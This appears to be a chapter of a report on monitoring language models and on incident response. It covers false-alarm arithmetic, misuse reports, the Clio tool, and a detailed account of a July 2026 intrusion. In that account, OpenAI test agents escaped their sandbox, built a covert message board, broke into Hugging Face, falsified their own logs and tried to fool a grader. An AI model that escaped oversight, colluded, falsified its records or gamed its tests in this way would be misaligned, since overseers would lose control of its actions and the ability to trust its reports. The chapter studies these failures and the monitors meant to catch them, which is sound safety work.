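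Monitoring a language model is in some ways harder than monitoring a computer network for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes signature detection, which looks for known signs of an attack, from anomaly detection, which looks for anything unusual for a particular user or machine. Both work less well on conversations. Known malicious software often contains a recognisable string of code, but people can word a harmful request in many ways, and an innocent person may use the same words. Unusual behaviour is also a weak signal, because the same customer may ask a chatbot about homework one day and a divorce the next. A bank's security analyst can phone an employee whose account shows unusual activity, whereas a model developer may know little more about a customer than an email address.

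### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare, as with the judges in section 4. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It raises 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, about 105 people would need a full working day to review one day's alerts.

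In general, let b be the base rate (the share of conversations that are harmful), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is:

(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b, the share of conversations that are harmful, is only one in 100,000, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. A detector that caught every harmful conversation would add five true alerts, and still only 1 per cent of all alerts would be true. A detector with a tenth of the false alarms would raise that share to about 9 per cent.

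Axelsson applied this reasoning to a small office network that records a million log entries a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten entries. If a detector caught every break-in and had a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms long before accuracy fell that low, because studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false, though no one had run such experiments on security staff.

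A slower classifier can reduce the reviewers' load. Suppose it re-examines the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations and keeps 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones, which two people could handle in a day. The system misses nine or ten more harmful conversations, in addition to the five that the fast classifier missed.

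This improvement depends on the slower classifier making mistakes as rarely on flagged conversations as on ordinary ones. It may make more on flagged ones, because the fast classifier has picked out the harmless conversations that look most harmful. For example, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety classifiers at Anthropic often flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Another classifier trained on similar examples might well make the same mistake. If the slower classifier wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless conversations it received instead of 1 per cent, reviewers would face 2,000 false alerts.

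| System (invented numbers) | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Fast classifier that catches every harmful conversation | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Fast classifier with a tenth of the false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both classifiers, with unrelated mistakes | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Both classifiers, with shared mistakes | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

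A developer can avoid the assumption by measuring the slower classifier's error rates on conversations that the fast one has already flagged.

Looking at whole accounts can help even more. Suppose the ten million conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, and ten of those accounts produce all 100 harmful conversations. The developer investigates an account only if the fast classifier flags at least three of its conversations. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated, a harmless account has about a one in eight million chance of reaching three, so the developer would investigate a harmless account about once every eight days. It would also almost certainly catch all ten offenders. But mistakes within one account usually are related. Someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons with the model, for example, could trigger the classifier every evening. An offender can also open more accounts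 and send only one or two harmful requests from each.

### What misuse reports describe

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. In another case, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through the project changed the default targets to 12 sites in Taiwan.

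OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams, covert influence campaigns and a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations". In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned.

These reports are good evidence that such misuse happens and that monitoring sometimes uncovers it. Other companies can also learn from them what to look for. They are much weaker evidence of how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as notable and new, not typical. Anthropic separately examined 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those where it knew enough about the attackers' techniques.

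Even a complete list of bans would leave out the cases nobody detected. If a company bans twice as many accounts as it did the year before, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it. The same uncertainty applies when a company finds little misuse. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may have prevented misuse, or the company may have failed to detect it. Fable 5 had also been available for only about two months of the period the report covered.

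A ban does not necessarily end misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Classifiers are designed to detect harms that someone has already defined. Anthropic built Clio to find other harms. It groups conversations by subject and describes each group, so analysts can study patterns without reading the conversations.

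Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. It then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A language model writes a title and description for each group, and Clio arranges the groups under broader headings. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

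For general research, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. Anthropic switches off both protections for safety investigations because it needs to find individual offenders, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The safety version is therefore closer to conventional monitoring with restricted access than to anonymous statistics.

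Clio's main advantage is revealing coordination. In one case it found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a spam operation and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio when it released a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 American elections, because staff could not predict every kind of misuse.

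Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, and looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged many people who wanted help with a CV. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison could not reveal harms that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

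Clio is poor at finding rare events, since a single request for help with a weapon does not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research teams use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic (2026) found that a badly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that the error was hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

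The privacy protections also have limits. An outside audit of the 2026 project failed to identify any users. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65 per cent of the artificial conversations they targeted.

### Problems that people notice first

Automated monitors also miss many ordinary faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0 per cent compared with 3.8 per cent.

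One reason is that monitors for ordinary software check whether a service is running. A typical one in the study raised an alarm if more than 4 per cent of calls to a service failed within an hour. It would detect a crash but not fluent nonsense from a model, because the call still succeeds. Users often had to report such answers themselves. Many of the monitors were adapted from older ones, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

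Chen and colleagues' figures provide little direct evidence about misuse. In the serious incidents they studied in detail, about 85 per cent of the problems were slow or failing services and failed installations, and only 14.5 per cent were bad output. Customers have every reason to report a slow service, but someone who has just obtained help with a crime will not report it. The 38.3 per cent also covers only incidents somebody noticed. It does show that a developer who relies on automated alerts alone would miss a large share even of the problems users are eager to report, which is a good reason to make reporting easy.

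### Where monitors cannot see

Some misuse escapes detection because the offender spreads it across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The companies collected more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which could look like a busy programmer's use.

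Other offenders combine several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as increasingly common, citing an influence campaign that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators. When Claude refused a request, the virologists' platform automatically sent it to a competitor's model, so neither company could see both the refusal and the answer. Companies can partly close this gap by sharing information, as Anthropic did with other laboratories in that case.

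When someone misuses a model through stolen access, the misuse appears under an honest customer's name. One French-speaking hacker collected other people's API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, and switched between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. In such cases, an account's history, which usually helps investigators, can be misleading.

A developer cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's machine. The researcher in China who planned attacks on air defences also ran a model on an internal network and connected it to the same software. Anthropic could learn from the work done with Claude that this model existed, but it had no record of what the model did. Someone who used only a downloaded model would leave no record with any developer.

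Harm may also happen after a conversation ends. A patient who takes a chatbot's bad advice may thank it and fall ill a week later, and a reviewer reading the log could not tell that the advice was bad without the relevant medical knowledge. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms can be discovered only through reports from the people affected, particularly when the effects are spread thinly over many people.

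Inside the company, monitoring covers only the systems connected to it. An engineer who starts a new agent on a spare research machine may not think to send its logs to the monitoring team. Monitors designed for customers' conversations may also work poorly on an agent that works alone for hours and legitimately changes the company's code.

### Privacy and stored logs

Conversations with chatbots contain medical histories, business plans and confessions, so there are good reasons not to keep them. Stored logs also attract thieves, and someone can sometimes work out who wrote a message even after names are removed. Many business customers insist on zero data retention agreements, under which the developer deletes their conversations at once. These agreements are useful to hospitals and law firms, but the virologists' platform also used one to hide the content of its users' requests.

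A fast classifier can still block a request without storing it, and Anthropic's biological classifier blocked one from a virologist on the platform. That request, which would normally have gone through the platform's hidden channel, led to the investigation. Without logs, however, a developer can't compare requests over weeks or search old ones for a kind of misuse it has only just learned about. The procurement manager in Moscow would have been much harder to detect without logs.

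Exclusions like these reduce the overall detection rate. Suppose a company stores and examines 80 per cent of its conversations and catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones among them. If harmful conversations are spread evenly, it catches 76 per cent of all harmful conversations. If half of them happen in the unexamined channels because offenders prefer those channels, it catches only 47.5 per cent.

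Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible while keeping enough to reconstruct how an incident happened, and they acknowledge that these aims conflict. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations quickly, keep flagged ones for longer and record who opens them. This works for harms that a classifier recognises at the time, but it would delete evidence of harms that nobody has yet defined, along with the ordinary conversations.

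### Estimating what the monitors miss

A developer could look for missed cases by reading a random sample of the conversations that its system did not flag, but this works badly for rare harms. If reviewers read 10,000 such conversations and find nothing harmful, the rule of three from section 4 gives an upper limit of 0.03 per cent, or about 3,000 harmful conversations in ten million. The review also intrudes on the privacy of users who did nothing wrong.

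Planted test cases are more efficient. Suppose staff write 200 harmful conversations and send them through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the reviewers. The system catches 190, so the estimated detection rate is 95 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 91 to 97 per cent. If reviewers also confirm 95 real cases in the same period, the estimated total is:

95 / 0.95 = 100

That leaves about five missed cases. The planted conversations should pass through every step, including human triage, because a tired reviewer may close a correct alert.

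The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. If real offenders disguise their requests better than the planted cases do, and the system catches only half of them, the 95 confirmed cases imply 190 in total, 95 of them undetected. The developer's records would look the same whether or not this was happening. Planting more cases of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this mistake. Axelsson defined the detection rate as the result of testing a detector on scenarios already known to be intrusions, so it cannot cover methods the testers have not thought of.

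Testers can make planted cases more realistic by copying past misuse, but the past cases they know about are mostly ones the system caught. An outside red team that knows how the monitors work could write harder cases. It could also spread a single scheme over many accounts and several weeks, which separate conversations would not test. If the monitor is a language model, testers should check that it is not simply recognising the artificial style of the planted conversations.

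Developers can also check their monitoring against tips from outside. Suppose other companies and the police tell a developer about 40 offenders who used its model, and its own system had already flagged 22 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 55 per cent for the kinds of misuse that outsiders notice. If the same system had caught 95 per cent of planted cases, the developer would have good reason to distrust that higher figure.

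Planted cases are more dependable for detecting change. If the system caught 190 of the 200 conversations last month and catches only 150 of the same ones today, something has gone wrong, even if the 200 represent real offenders poorly. The cause might be a classifier update or an overloaded review team.

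## Incident response and investigation: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

An alert limits harm only if somebody acts on it. Incident response is the work of deciding what to stop, repairing the damage and finding out why it happened. In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Some OpenAI staff had noticed unusual behaviour by such agents about six weeks earlier.

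### Detection, containment, recovery and review

Security teams commonly divide incident response into detection, containment, recovery and review. Suppose a thief uses an employee's password to copy files from a company's server. The company detects the theft when it notices a login from an unfamiliar country. It contains the damage by cancelling the password and disconnecting the server. To recover, it rebuilds the server from a clean copy and puts it back into service. In the review, it works out how the thief got the password and what would have prevented the theft.

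Each stage is harder when the cause is a model's behaviour. An agent has permission to use the company's computers, so to detect a problem, staff must notice that it is doing its task in a way nobody intended. To contain it, they may have to find and stop thousands of copies and cancel any passwords the copies have collected. To recover, the developer must rebuild servers and also retrain the model, return to an earlier version or restrict what it can reach, because the same model may do the same thing on a new server. Reviewers then have to explain behaviour that no programmer wrote.

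OpenAI went through all four stages in about a week in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' complaints and its own checks had made it clear that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

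In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said a likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. None of those tests measured flattery. OpenAI recovered easily by returning to an earlier version. It had no such option in the 2026 intrusion, when the harm happened on another company's computers.

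### Warnings from May to July

During training and testing, OpenAI runs many copies of a model at once. Each copy usually works alone on its own task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. On 12 May 2026, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking for it in an internal service for installing software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet from tasks that did not allow it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

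On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call largely understood the problem but did not contain it, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuilt service was running by 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

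The response was quick and competent by the standards of an ordinary break-in, but it left the cause in place. The model that later led the intrusion had been in training while the message board and internet access existed, and the rebuild of the service did not change it. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again, and later on 8 July they set up a new message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the July response had not grasped that the first board existed or what it meant, although other employees had seen it in May and June.

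On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face account passwords exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face. By 13 July they had run commands on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from a single foothold to control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

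Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had already lost most of its force. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research non-profits METR and Redwood Research, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including every agent that the investigators identified as a main coordinator. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. The containment may therefore have been partly luck.

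### Two companies investigate the same attack

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. The company did not know whose model was responsible. It had also changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

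The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The agents were then still active inside OpenAI's own network. An alert on 19 July led responders to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that OpenAI's systems appeared in Hugging Face's records of the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI itself. No OpenAI alert had revealed the intrusion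 into Hugging Face while it was happening.

OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but it later found another copy running and stopped it on 29 July. It also ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. A company needs to know which copies of a model are running to be sure it has stopped them all, so OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company.

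Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July and that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published their inquiry.

### Three accounts of the intrusion

Hugging Face, the victim, wrote its account from more than 17,000 events recorded on its own systems, so it could reconstruct what the intruder did but not why. It reasonably assumed that an attacker was using the agents on purpose, and thought they might be running on either a jailbroken commercial model or an openly available one. It first tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an openly available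 model, on its own machines. Blocking a victim that is trying to respond to an attack is a serious drawback of the filters described in section 5.

OpenAI could see both sides of the intrusion. It had the agents' commands, written reasoning and training records, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Only its account covers the whole period from May to July. But the company was examining its own failure, and it says it is still separately reviewing how its staff responded to the early signs. Readers therefore learn that someone advised against stopping the test on 27 June, but not what that person knew or what rule they were following.

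| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 16 July | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August | 26 August |
| Evidence | Records of its own systems | Its own logs, the agents' reasoning and training records | About 1,300 agents' records and the message board, all supplied by OpenAI |
| Best guide to | What the intruder did at Hugging Face | The sequence of events and the part played by training | How the agents reasoned and cooperated |
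| Main weakness | No view of the agents' reasoning or owner | A company investigating itself | OpenAI set the dates and could remove material |

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with the company, and the inquiry covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. They also could not examine whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data.

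OpenAI could also remove anything confidential from the published text. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the text notes it. One such note concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that while drafting it kept in mind that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, several of which are unflattering to OpenAI. Still, investigators who depend on a company's invitation are free to judge only the evidence the company shows them.

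The investigators checked how much was missing from the records by taking a random sample of messages from the board and trying to find the agent behind each one. On their first two visits, they had records from about 285 agents, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the records covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and probably identified the agent behind six more.

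The complete set showed that the operation was unexpectedly large. About 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents assigned tasks to one another and invented rules for pausing or vetoing an action. When some raised concerns about impostors, they began to sign messages cryptographically.

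OpenAI and METR emphasize different parts of this record. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and declined to join, and one that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner through a hacked system and ask for access. METR confirms such cases but found that ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. METR's proportions are more useful than OpenAI's examples for deciding how far to rely on agents to restrain or report one another.

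### Falsified records and an unreliable reader

The accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence that they did in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 records (about 7 per cent), where the record showed a different command from the one the computer had run. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

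Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave METR. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference. The difference matters because the reliability of an investigation, like that of a monitor, depends on its records. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign that agents had used the technique on a large scale. If they had, METR would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill. But it could not rule out more skilful changes designed to avoid detection.

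The investigators discovered these falsifications only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the two days it first offered, one of the most important findings would probably have stayed hidden.

The investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the records, label behaviour and write up the results, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Staff checked samples by hand and found that the model had missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had written a misleadingly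 innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read the records, was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators had little choice but to use a model, since people could not have read so much in six days. Counts that depend on the model's judgement deserve less trust than the broad findings, which rest on many records and partly on messages that staff read directly. A future inquiry could have a model from another developer label the same sample, as Hugging Face did in effect by using GLM-5.2, and have people settle the disagreements.

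### How the explanation changed

ExploitGym gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not let anyone in. The test's creators estimate that these make up about 30 to 40 per cent of the total. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

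When OpenAI (2026) first explained the intrusion on 21 July, it wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. It called these findings preliminary. The August investigation found that the agents already had the answers when they broke in. About two days earlier, within hours of setting up the new board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

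The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag not obtained by the intended method. They therefore held back the flags they had calculated and looked for ways to fool the grader, hoping that Hugging Face's files would reveal how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because they could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

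To measure these motives, METR had a model label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. The main reason was the grader for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These percentages are rough, because METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and an agent might have wanted other agents' records for either purpose. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour. But the labels do not affect the finding that the agents already had the flags, which makes the July explanation at best incomplete.

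Many agents also worked to help the others. To get results that would help the group, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, occasionally after other agents pressured them. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for cooperating, and believes they carried this habit over to settings without that tool.

The two explanations require different fixes. If agents were only stealing answers, a developer could keep the answers off the internet. That would do little about agents that have the answers and try to deceive a grader. To address those, the developer needs to remove impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting them, and to keep records where no agent can alter them. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying a broken task and stopping. A company that had based its fixes on the explanation of 21 July could easily have omitted this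 reward.

### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It had not applied them to this test. The claim covers several safeguards, and the evidence for each is different.

OpenAI's filters for hacking requests would almost certainly have raised an alarm, and METR thinks they would likely have blocked many of the steps in the attack. But OpenAI had switched them off because ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software, so the filters would also have flagged agents that were doing what the test required. With alarms for every agent, staff would not have been able to use them to find the ones that had left the test environment.

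OpenAI also tested a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and found that the tendency to attack other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI did not name the model. Even a reduction of that size might not have prevented the attack. About 700 agents took part, and a hundredth of that is seven, but it took only one to find the exposed passwords and share them. However, if so few agents had been inclined to misbehave, the message board might never have grown.

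Another safeguard has a second model review an agent's riskier actions before they happen. OpenAI tried it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This result bears more directly on the question because the reviewer judges single actions and can block them. The reviewer would also need to be as good at approving the legitimate hacking that the test requires as it is at flagging dangerous actions.

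In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that the system it was using by late August to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had revised its monitoring, and in its review it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting these kinds of behaviour. A good result on the same incident is therefore weak evidence that the monitors of early July would have caught it, or that the new ones will catch something different.

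OpenAI gave no false alarm rate with this claim either. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and if a monitor had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 agents, staff would have had 300 false alerts. A fairer trial would settle the monitor's design first, then run it on incidents its designers had not studied and on a large number of ordinary tests.

An alert a day earlier might also have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. On 9 July, nearly two days before the breach at Hugging Face, agents broke into a program the customer was running and used it as a base for the later attack.

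Above all, the claim assumes that staff would have acted on the alert. In June they received a correct alert, found the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI was also monitoring many of its training runs before July, but it discovered only afterwards that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model. Either the monitors did not cover that training, or they missed the behaviour, or nobody acted on what they found.

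OpenAI's new rules address this weakness more directly than a better detector would. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule will interrupt some harmless research, and the company will be tempted to relax it if false alarms are common.

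### Finding the cause of a model's behaviour

Engineers cannot trace a model's failure to a faulty line of code, so investigators have to consider a wider range of causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide these causes into system factors, such as the training data, contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to tell which factors contributed. Public reports seldom contain this information, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it and provide it on request.

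The intrusion had causes of all three kinds. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a high reward. The context included impossible tasks, a service that many agents shared, and very large allowances of computing time. In OpenAI's data, agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board. The cognitive factors included the mistaken belief about the grader and a readiness to treat other agents' messages as authoritative. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

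A list of causes does not show which mattered most. To find out, investigators need to rerun the model, changing one condition at a time, for example by removing the impossible tasks or the messages from other agents. OpenAI did this in its experiment with different instructions. METR could not, because OpenAI had encrypted the main model and told the investigators that not even its own researchers could use it. Encrypting a dangerous model is a sensible way to contain it, but it denies investigators the best evidence. A developer could keep one copy on computers with no outside connections and let investigators run supervised experiments on it.

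Containment had already destroyed other evidence. The rebuild on 6 July erased the messages on the first board, and METR saw only one agent's record from before that date. AI developers need to make a habit of copying the logs, the prompts and the exact version of the model before they repair anything.

In late July, before its investigation at OpenAI began, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, The Decoder reported. METR's investigation did only part of this. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Those questions matter most for preventing a repeat, and the only public account of training's role is OpenAI's.

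In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an air crash without the airline's invitation and demand its records, and it publishes its own findings. A body with similar powers over AI developers could have chosen which dates to examine and included the decision of 27 June. It would also have taken time to set up, whereas METR and Redwood were at work within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. Voluntary access is much better than none, and OpenAI deserves credit for adding data when the investigators showed that theirs was incomplete. But a company with more to hide could choose not to invite investigators.

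### What one incident can establish

The intrusion proves that agents can leave a test environment, cooperate without permission and break into another company without any human directing them, but it does not show how often this happens. Dividing the 1,200 agents on the board by the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched would not give a useful failure rate, because the agents influenced one another and are statistically closer to one event than to 1,200. Many would probably never have attacked anyone if a few had not set up the board.

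The intrusion was not the only such incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that a day earlier OpenAI had described pausing a different model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub. The Decoder adds that METR had documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. These cases make it hard to dismiss the intrusion as a freak accident, though most were far less serious, and they include only what somebody noticed and disclosed. To estimate how often such incidents happen, developers would have to record all of them, including the minor ones, and count the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

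## Who must report incidents, and what the records show

California said its AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, and New York's law will too from January 2027. But most of these requirements apply only after someone has suffered serious harm. Public databases cover a wider range of events, mainly drawn from the news, but nobody can work out how often AI systems fail from either the databases or the reports to authorities.

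### What counts as an incident

Sidhu and colleagues compared existing definitions of an incident and found that most of those written for governments count only harm that has happened. Other definitions also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain other legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Many databases and researchers have borrowed this definition. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The EU's AI Act uses a similar list for its "serious incidents" but requires most of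 the harms to be more severe. For example, a disruption of infrastructure has to be "serious and irreversible".

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Near misses | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require injury, death or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another suitable authority in an emergency | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
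| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as California | Yearly reports by that office |
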